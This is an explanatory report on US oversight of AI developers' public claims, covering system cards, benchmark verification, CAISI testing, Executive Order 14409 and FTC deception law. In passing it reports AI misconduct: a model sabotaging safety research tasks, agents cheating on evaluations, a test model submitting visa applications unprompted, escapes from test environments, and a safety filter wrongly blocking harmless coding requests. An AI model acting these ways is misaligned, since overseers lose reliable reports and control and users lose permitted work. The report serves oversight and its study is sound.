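# Who audits AI companies' public claims about capabilities and safety in the United States

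## What AI companies claim and what it takes to check it

A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in AI policy call these companies frontier developers. A frontier developer usually publishes a system card with each new model, a document that reports the model's test results and describes its safeguards. Developers also publish safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They make further claims in launch announcements and risk reports.

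AI companies write nearly all of the public claims about their systems' capabilities and safety. They choose the tests, run most of them and decide which results to publish. Customers, investors, insurers and lawmakers have to decide how much to believe, and no federal body in the United States has the ongoing job of checking whether the claims are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or the food supply. They think more disclosure would be of limited help, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that test or audit AI models, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

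### Three kinds of claim

Some public claims are about capability. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs. Such claims are harder to check than they look, because the score depends heavily on how the company ran the test, even if somebody else could in principle run it too. Comparisons between companies' models can also mislead when every figure is accurate. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding benchmark by 49.1% to 41.1%, with Fable at its "Xhigh" effort setting and Carbon at medium. (Effort settings control how much computation a model spends on a task. More computation does not always help, and at the highest setting Fable cost more per task and scored lower.) On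 a cybersecurity benchmark in the same launch comparison, the companies had used different tasks.

A safety claim is a judgement that some risk is low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model "poses very low alignment risk", though higher than earlier Sonnet models. Alignment risk is, roughly, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic reaches this judgement by combining test results with assumptions about what the model could do and who would notice, so a checker has to examine both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published the following month, bases its risk assessment partly on the claim that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as very low risk. Checking the claim about Opus 5 therefore requires checking the one about Fable 5 too.

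Safety claims can also mislead through emphasis, which checking each sentence for accuracy would miss. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card includes a British government institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but puts it under a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

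Companies also make claims about their own conduct, such as that they followed their safety framework. The Sonnet 5 card also includes a claim of this kind. In it, Anthropic writes that it tested the model's risk in several areas "as outlined in our RSP", the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its safety framework. Questioning the model cannot confirm this. The evidence is in internal records of which tests the policy required, when staff ran them, what they found, and who approved the release.

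### From evaluation to enforcement

Public debate tends to run together several activities that differ in what they can establish.

An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, whoever runs it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted users. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and had access to the model through the API, the interface that lets outside software send it requests. Anthropic also provided some information, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final text that appeared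 in Anthropic's system card.

METR's work is a useful outside measurement, but it is not an audit, which is an independent check of a company's claims or practices against evidence and a stated standard, ending in a conclusion others can rely on. METR measured how good the model is at AI research, whereas an auditor would start from Anthropic's claims and ask for the evidence behind them. Brundage and colleagues' definition of a frontier AI audit also requires deep, secure access to non-public information and an assessment of the company's systems and practices as well as its claims. They want auditors to look at the whole company because tests of the model alone can miss other risks. A model might pass every test and still be stolen because the company's computer security is weak, or do harm inside the company before any customer has used it.

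A certifying body uses an audit's findings to declare that a product or company meets a standard, typically for a fixed period. Buyers can then rely on the certificate without reading the audit report, but the certificate can become outdated if the product keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire automatically once their underlying assumptions no longer hold. A certificate valid for a full year would be hard to reconcile with that proposal.

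An investigation starts from a suspicion that something specific went wrong. Investigators follow that suspicion, often with legal power to demand documents and testimony, whereas audits and certifications usually run on a schedule or by agreement, with a scope set in advance. Enforcement means imposing a consequence, such as a fine, an order to correct a statement or a ban on selling the product. Investigators can close a case without enforcement. Enforcers can also act on evidence from someone else's audit, which is one reason audits matter even when they carry no penalties of their own.

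### Six questions to ask of any checker

Plenty of organisations do something in this area. Whether one of them audits public claims comes down to six questions.

1. Is it the body's duty? A body that merely may check can also decline to, or lose its funding or its interest.
2. Can it compel access? If not, the company sets the terms. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.
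3. Does it measure for itself? Someone who only reads the company's results can catch contradictions in them, but will struggle to catch a badly run test.
4. Does it compare the result with what the company said? This sounds too obvious to ask. Yet an agency could test models for years, for its own purposes, without anyone there opening a system card.
5. Does it publish? Otherwise the people who heard the claim never hear the correction.
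6. Does anything follow if the claim was false?

### One score, worked through

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a fair test case because it is unusually well documented. It contains 240 freelance projects, ranging from architecture and product design to data analysis and game development. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, and the whole set was worth more than $140,000. An AI agent receives the client's brief and input files and produces finished work. Human evaluators compare this with the professional's work and score it 1 if a reasonable client would not accept it, 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and 3 if it is better. The headline figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

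The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, created the benchmark with the company Scale AI. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) then reported 41.3%, about double the roughly 21% in the same table for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considered the gain on this benchmark enough by itself to establish that the model can handle previously impossible tasks.

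No one has a duty to check the figure. The Center and Scale AI maintain public leaderboards, but they choose which models to test. Other trackers take their numbers from those leaderboards, as the research institute Epoch AI does on its page *Remote Labor Index*.

Outside evaluators also cannot compel access. This matters less for Fable 5.2, which anyone can pay to use, but it matters a great deal for models that are not on general sale. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 publicly, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, so the British government institute could test it but evaluators without special access could not. A company may also test something its customers cannot buy. Simula's researchers found that several of the strongest scores in the Fable 5 card were impossible for outsiders to reproduce. Some depended on internal testing frameworks, very large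 computing budgets or configurations missing from the public API. The researchers add that this is common across the industry.

The measurement looks easier to check, at least for the benchmark's owners. They have the projects and the graders, and they invite requests on their page to have a model evaluated. Outsiders can't repeat the full test, because the owners keep 230 of the 240 projects private to prevent the answers from leaking into training data. With only the ten public projects, a single project changes the score by ten points. Outsiders can also run a different test. Hong (2026) did this for Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, testing six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This result neither confirms nor refutes the 41.3% figure, because both the tasks and the standard were different.

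The Center publishes its results, but somebody would still have to compare its figure for Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's and check that both came from the same setup. If the figures disagreed, a federal agency would have to take up the case under general laws against deceiving consumers or investors before any penalty could follow.

To confirm the score, an outsider would most need to know who graded the work. The Center once built an automated judge and calibrated it on four older models, where it matched the human result of about 3%. On newer models it ranked them in nearly the right order, but its scores were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% where human evaluators gave 6.25%, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8% where they gave 8.33%. Inflation on that scale would turn a true rate of 14% to 18% into 41%. If Scale AI's evaluators graded Fable 5.2, as they grade the Center's own runs, their confirmation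 would settle most of the matter. If anyone else did, an outsider would want the finished work and the evaluators' written justification for each mark, to regrade a sample.

The outsider would also need the exact version of the model, with the same safeguards it had during the test. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter, the model's score on one coding benchmark fell by about ten points, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. The filter flagged harmless coding requests and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Testers then have to decide whether to count a refused request as a failure or accept the other model's answer, and different testers of Fable 5 made different choices.

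The score also depends on the working conditions. The Center gives each model up to 24 hours per project, a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second AI agent criticises the work and sends it back for revision until it approves the work or the money runs out, which the Center says improves results. A company with a bigger budget or a better critic could honestly report a higher score. It could also run the test several times and publish only the best result, so the outsider needs to know how many runs there were.

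Anyone reporting a score also needs to state how many projects it covers. A score of 41.3% could mean 95 of the 230 private projects or 99 of all 240. This ambiguity may already have caused a small discrepancy. *AISN #76*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, while the Center's results page has 15.8%. These match 37 of 230 and 38 of 240, though that explanation is a guess. The difference is trivial next to the statistical uncertainty. If the projects are a random sample of freelance work, a score of 41.3% on 230 of them has a margin of error of about six points either way. The lead over the models that scored 21% is far too big for chance to explain, but a leaderboard figure of 39% would be no evidence that Anthropic had misreported anything.

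All this is for one number, on a public benchmark with cooperative owners. "Very low alignment risk" has no leaderboard.

### Who is supposed to check

"Supposed to" can mean what the law assigns or what people think ought to happen. In the legal sense, several federal bodies hold some of the powers in the six questions, but none holds all six. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers or investors.

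People disagree about who should check AI companies' claims, and there are five main views. Some would leave the work to government agencies that test models by agreement with the companies, as CAISI does now. Others think existing laws against false statements are enough if agencies use them. A third group wants companies to hire outside auditors, much as they hire accountants to check their books. A fourth wants the law to require auditors and license them as "independent verification organizations." The most demanding proposal is mandatory government testing before companies may release their models. Much of the disagreement is about whether an auditor can be independent of the company that pays it, and whether outsiders can measure what the companies claim at all.

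## What federal agencies test today

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, comes closer than any other federal body to checking what AI companies claim. Developers often let it test their most capable models before release. Under a June 2026 presidential order, security agencies can also examine how well new models can hack. Both kinds of testing require the developer's consent, and both are meant to inform the government about what AI can do, not to verify companies' statements for the public.

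### An office with no law behind it

The Biden administration announced the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. President Trump rescinded the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute remained. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes CAISI in its title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In autumn 2026 the administration renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's website still uses both names for the office.

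Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI. The Commerce Secretary sets its duties and can change them at any time, and no statute gives its staff a right to access AI models. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official told reporters everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still filling in.

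It has also become less clear who CAISI's staff answer to. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the office could gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

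The duties of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are in tension. Its web page lists testing American models for national security risks, but also guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. Its staff may do all of this honestly, but an outsider who reads a favourable result about an American model next to an unfavourable one about a Chinese model has to bear in mind that CAISI also has the task of promoting the American model.

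### What happens in a pre-release test

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements, which set out how NIST would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan, according to the agency's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta, which also trains frontier models, appears in neither announcement.

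A test begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a model that the public can't use yet. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model with its safeguards on will usually refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and testers can't tell from the refusal whether it is able to. They want to learn what the model could do for somebody who got past the safeguards, or who stole the model and removed them.

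Federal testers look for abilities that matter to national security, mainly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part or comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the government's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. The government and the developer share information, and the developer may fix what the testers found, which NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay a launch, so the developer decides when to release the model and what to write about it.

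Testing a model without its safeguards can check only some public claims. It is the right test when a developer states that its model lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon. Developers more often claim that the product as sold, safeguards included, is safe enough. To check that claim, a tester also needs the released version and time to try to break its protections.

One such measurement is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISI helped to build with Scale AI, the company that co-created the Remote Labor Index. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that each question has both good and bad possible uses. For example, the same process for synthesising a protein could yield something useful or something harmful. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically got about half right, and the best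 got about 67%. The models often recognised that a question was potentially dangerous but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals than they found where the risk was high and the benefit low.

Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. A score on 600 questions is only indirect evidence of uplift. A model might answer two-thirds of them correctly and add nothing to what a determined reader could learn from textbooks, while one that got half of them wrong could still help a novice past the one step that had stopped them. Comparing people who have the model with people who don't measures uplift directly. CAISI is still working out how to do this well. It released a draft for comment in November 2026, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and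 will take responses until 22 February 2027.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. The figure is hard to interpret because it covers tests before and after release, one model may account for several evaluations, and NIST gave no breakdown by company or result.

### Which results are public

The public has seen few of CAISI's results on American models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The office could still publish when the companies were willing, and at the end of 2024 it issued reports on two models that are now long out of date, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it had tested jointly with the British institute.

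CAISI has been more forthcoming about Chinese models. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro among its recent AI work, and CAISI's own page features an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI needed no permission to test them and presumably had no confidentiality terms to respect in reporting the results. CAISI relies on agreements to test models from the companies whose claims reach most American customers.

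In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) repeats this account from another outlet, which cited several unnamed people. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", which is slightly too strong. CAISI has kept issuing guidance, and it must have published its assessment of GLM-5.2 after Hsiao's article appeared, because Z.ai released that model six days after the article. CAISI does seem to have stopped reporting on how the leading American models perform.

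The guidance is still somewhat useful for checking a company's numbers. One NIST paper argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use in their analysis. CAISI has also written on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which matters because a company can report a score accurately without knowing that its model cheated to get it.

CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support the testing of models when agencies buy them. These tests could hold sellers to their claims, since an agency can refuse to buy a model that doesn't do what the seller said. They would protect only one customer, though a large one. NIST also has a testing programme outside CAISI. According to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026), it will start with quantum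 science, genomics and public safety, which are not closely related to the claims in a typical system card.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a second route for testing. Most of the order concerns defending government computer networks. Section 3 deals with new models and puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. It lists NIST, CAISI's parent, only among the bodies to consult.

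The section gave these agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the Director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. In the same period, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

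Under such a framework, a developer training a promising model could ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government would choose those partners together. The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. News coverage tends to omit both details and describe a 30-day review before launch.

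The order also states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that skips the whole process does not violate the order.

The Congressional Research Service found that the order does not define a covered frontier model, provides no new money, and leaves it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. Major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might draw the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the problems. The service also warned that storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers. Companies that take part may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately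 try to make a model misbehave. The questions about red-teaming are the most relevant to public claims, because readers of a system card cannot see those internal results.

The administration finished the framework in August but has not released it to the public. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that month that many details of the new process remained confidential. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Around the start of November, the administration nonetheless declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing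 Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's questions secret, but it is less clear why the framework's terms should be secret too. Without those terms, outsiders can't tell what a developer promises when it joins, whether it may withdraw halfway through a test, or whether it has any say over the findings. A company could truthfully announce that it took part in the government's review, and its customers couldn't tell how much that meant.

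The government does have compulsory powers over AI models, and it used one about ten days after Trump signed the order. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 13 June in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary scheme. A developer might share more, hoping to avoid sudden controls, or share less for fear that a bad test result would trigger them. Export controls restrict who may have a model, but they don't require anyone to check whether the developer described it accurately.

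### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's newest AI body is a task force that coordinates policy and does not run tests. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump has also named AI czar. Clayton leads it with Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, who took over the government's personnel office the same year.

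The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI. By that count, the window ends on 12 February 2027. The members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director will also run a working group on the White House accord, the voluntary safety pledge that six AI companies signed in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". In November, the Associated Press found that the administration had not yet said how it would monitor compliance.

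Michael's job, building a system for companies to report incidents, bears most directly on their claims. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users' tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

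In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published related guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. These include notifying the government of incidents and sharing information with the public. The guidance defines a control incident, roughly, as one in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take.

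A file of such incidents would help check safety claims. If a company calls the risk from its model very low and has reported four escapes from its test environment that quarter, somebody should compare the two. But the company decides which events are significant enough to report and writes the reports itself, so the reports also need checking. The firms with the weakest monitoring will also find the fewest incidents to report.

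### Why the Government Accountability Office does not fill the gap

Auditing AI companies' public claims is not the job of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, though it may seem well suited to the work. It has experienced auditors, a reputation for independence and a legal basis that no president can revoke by executive order. It also published a framework for auditing AI systems in 2021.

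The GAO examines how government agencies spend money and run programmes, usually because a law or a congressional committee has told it to. It has broad rights to see agencies' records and narrower rights to see those of federal contractors. A company's claims to customers or investors do not give the GAO authority to audit it. GAO auditors could examine how well CAISI tests models and why it stopped publishing. They could also ask, on Congress's behalf, to see the framework that the White House has withheld. Congress could request this work without passing a law, and it would be useful, but it would not check the claims in companies' system cards.

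### The case for testing by agreement

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to the government's classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, the subjects of some of the most important claims about AI models. That knowledge lets government testers write questions and judge answers that a private evaluator couldn't. Max Fenkell, who runs policy at Scale AI, told FedScoop that for DualChem, the company contributed skill in building tests and the government contributed expertise about the risks. The government also chose chemistry as the subject.

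Developers have given CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards off, which are among the most sensitive things they have. They might well be slower to give one to a body that could fine them for what it found. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots rests on a similar theory, that people disclose more when they won't be punished for it. Under a compulsory regime, the testing body could have a legal right of access to a model and still get less candour from its developer about the model's faults.

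Secrecy also has benefits. A detailed report on how far a model got towards a chemical weapon might help someone trying to make one. Tests also have to stay out of training data, which is why, according to Fenkell, DualChem's designers used questions that no model had seen and withheld the data. Outsiders then have to take the result on trust, but it will measure the model's ability rather than its memory of the questions.

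Agreements are also quick to make and change. Trump's order allowed 60 days for designing the framework, and the administration had finished it by August. CAISI could renegotiate its agreements when its priorities changed, without waiting for Congress. New models arrive every few months, so a legislature would struggle to write testing requirements that were still relevant when they took effect. OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. OpenAI may find the tests useful, though a sceptic would argue that companies seldom lobby for scrutiny they fear.

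### The case against

The first weakness is that CAISI's agreements and the order cover only developers that choose to take part. A developer with nothing to hide has little reason to refuse, so those that do refuse are likely to be the ones whose claims most need checking. Public pressure helps less than it might because nobody publishes a list of the models that have been reviewed, so a company could probably skip a round quietly without consequences.

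The government also keeps the results private, and it withholds more than the argument for secrecy justifies. CAISI could keep its questions, methods and dangerous details secret and still say in one sentence whether its results were consistent with what the developer wrote. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. Car buyers can use a crash rating without understanding the engineering, but CAISI provides no equivalent for people who rely on AI companies' claims.

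The arrangement is also fragile, as the fate of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows. President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year to investigate serious cyber incidents, much as other investigators study plane crashes. Its members were officials and private experts. The board could not subpoena anyone and relied on companies to cooperate.

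In 2024 the board reported on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Microsoft had published an account of the likely cause. The board found that the company did not know the cause, and criticised it for leaving the inaccurate statement uncorrected for months. Microsoft amended the statement after repeated questions from the board, as the review was finishing. The board, a federal body with no compulsory powers, was able to get the claim changed because it had a duty to publish what it learned and Microsoft knew a report was coming.

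In January 2025, days into Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks. No law had created the board, so removing it did not require a vote in Congress.

The same could happen to CAISI. It has survived a change of president and two changes of name, which suggests that officials of both parties find it useful, and it was still gaining partners through agreements in May 2026. But it could lose its purpose without closing. Its reports on leading models appear to have ended, and as far as anyone outside knows, that took a single instruction. The wider system also depends heavily on individuals. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes how Susie Wiles, as White House chief of staff, spent eight months coordinating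 the departments that deal with AI, and how staff upheavals then left a gap. Several bills would give CAISI or its parent department firmer legal powers, but none is law.

### CAISI and the order's review against the six questions

| Question | CAISI | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the body's duty? | Testing is, on the Commerce Secretary's instructions. Checking claims is not. | Agencies had to build the process. No one has to check claims. |
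| Can it compel access? | No, though it can test open-weight models without asking | No |
| Does it measure for itself? | Yes | Yes, for cyber abilities |
| Does it compare the result with what the company said? | Not as one of its listed duties | The order does not ask for this |
| Does it publish? | Guidance and some reports, recently on Chinese models | The benchmark is classified and the framework withheld |
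| Does anything follow if the claim was false? | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic |

Of the six, CAISI does best on measurement, which is the hardest to build from nothing. Even with funding, it develops slowly because it requires specialists, secure facilities and experience working with developers. Comparing the results with companies' public claims would cost little by contrast, since CAISI already has results for many leading models and system cards are free to download.

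Timing is the main practical obstacle to checking companies' claims. A pre-release test happens before the company has published its system card, so there may be no claim to check yet. The developer may also change the model or its safeguards between the test and the launch. CAISI would have to read the system card after publication and confirm that the released version matched the tested one. The agreements already allow testing after release, so this would need no new kind of access. CAISI would need an instruction to do the check and permission to publish the result, but the administration appears to have moved toward publishing less.

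The order's review would be harder to adapt. Its results are classified, so it is difficult to compare them with public claims without revealing something about them. The review also measures only one kind of ability, so it doesn't cover most of what developers claim. A model could fall well short of the NSA's threshold and still have a system card full of errors about its reliability, its behaviour or the company's procedures.

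Neither CAISI nor the agencies behind the review can penalise a false statement. If CAISI's testers found that a developer had misled the public, they could ask it to correct the record or refer the matter to an agency that enforces laws against deception.

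## Relying on laws against false statements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against companies whose false claims about AI deceive consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act when such claims deceive investors. Some people think the country needs no new auditor for AI because a company that lies about its model to either group is already breaking the law.

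Officials from both parties have said that these laws apply to AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said when announcing a group of AI cases in September 2024 that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". In December 2025, under a Republican chairman, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", in a statement quoted by the law firm Wiggin and Dana. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that agencies and courts should use existing consumer protection laws, recall powers and liability rules before Congress creates new regulators for AI.

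A writer for the website The State of AI argues that for years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with few consequences, and that the talk helped its brand. The writer contrasts this with a prospectus, the document a company gives to people who may buy its shares, in which "risk factors are a legal representation about what management believes could go wrong." A company should choose its words more carefully when it may have to defend them in court than when it is writing a blog post.

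### How the FTC decides that a claim is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Since 1983 the FTC has treated a practice as deceptive when it meets three conditions:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something in a way that was likely to mislead.
2. A customer behaving reasonably in the circumstances would have taken the misleading meaning.
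3. The point was material, which means that it was likely to affect what the customer bought or did.

The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone in particular fell for it.

A developer that invented a benchmark score and advertised it would plainly violate Section 5. The outcome is less certain when the score is real but the developer got it with an internal setup that customers cannot buy, as Simula's researchers found with some of the scores in the Fable 5 card. A reasonable customer might assume the score describes the product on sale. The FTC's case would then depend on how clearly the company had explained the setup.

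Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The FTC set out this rule in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field think is reasonable. If a company writes that "tests show" something, it must have those tests.

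This rule is the best part of existing law for dealing with AI safety claims. The FTC could ask what evidence a developer had on the day it published a statement such as "very low alignment risk". It would not have to prove the statement false, which would be extremely difficult. Somebody would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), noted that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing and expected them to require information about how a company had trained and tested its model.

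The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to file special reports, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, asking among other things how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. It could also order every frontier developer to provide the evidence behind its latest system card. This is the closest power any federal office has to a general auditor's, but the FTC has no duty to use it.

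The penalties are weaker than the investigative powers. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away one of the FTC's main ways of recovering customers' money.

### Workado's 98 percent

In April 2025 the FTC applied these rules to a claim about an AI model's accuracy. Workado sold AI Content Detector, a tool for telling whether a human or an AI had written a text. The company advertised accuracy of over 98% on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that the product "did no better than a coin toss", as quoted in the National Law Review, and that independent testing put its accuracy at 53% on general-purpose content.

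The FTC attributed the gap to the training of the detector's underlying model, which it alleged had prepared the model to classify only academic writing. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The company settled without a fine. The FTC announced that the final order bars Workado from advertising its detectors' accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as it claims.

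In this case, a federal agency compared a company's public claim about an AI model with a measurement and got the company to stop making the claim. The case was unusually easy because anyone could buy the product and test it, each answer was right or wrong, and the claim and the measurement differed by 45 percentage points. If an outsider regraded Fable 5.2's work on the Remote Labor Index and got 36% instead of Anthropic's 41.3%, the FTC would have to work out whether the company had overstated its score or the graders had disagreed.

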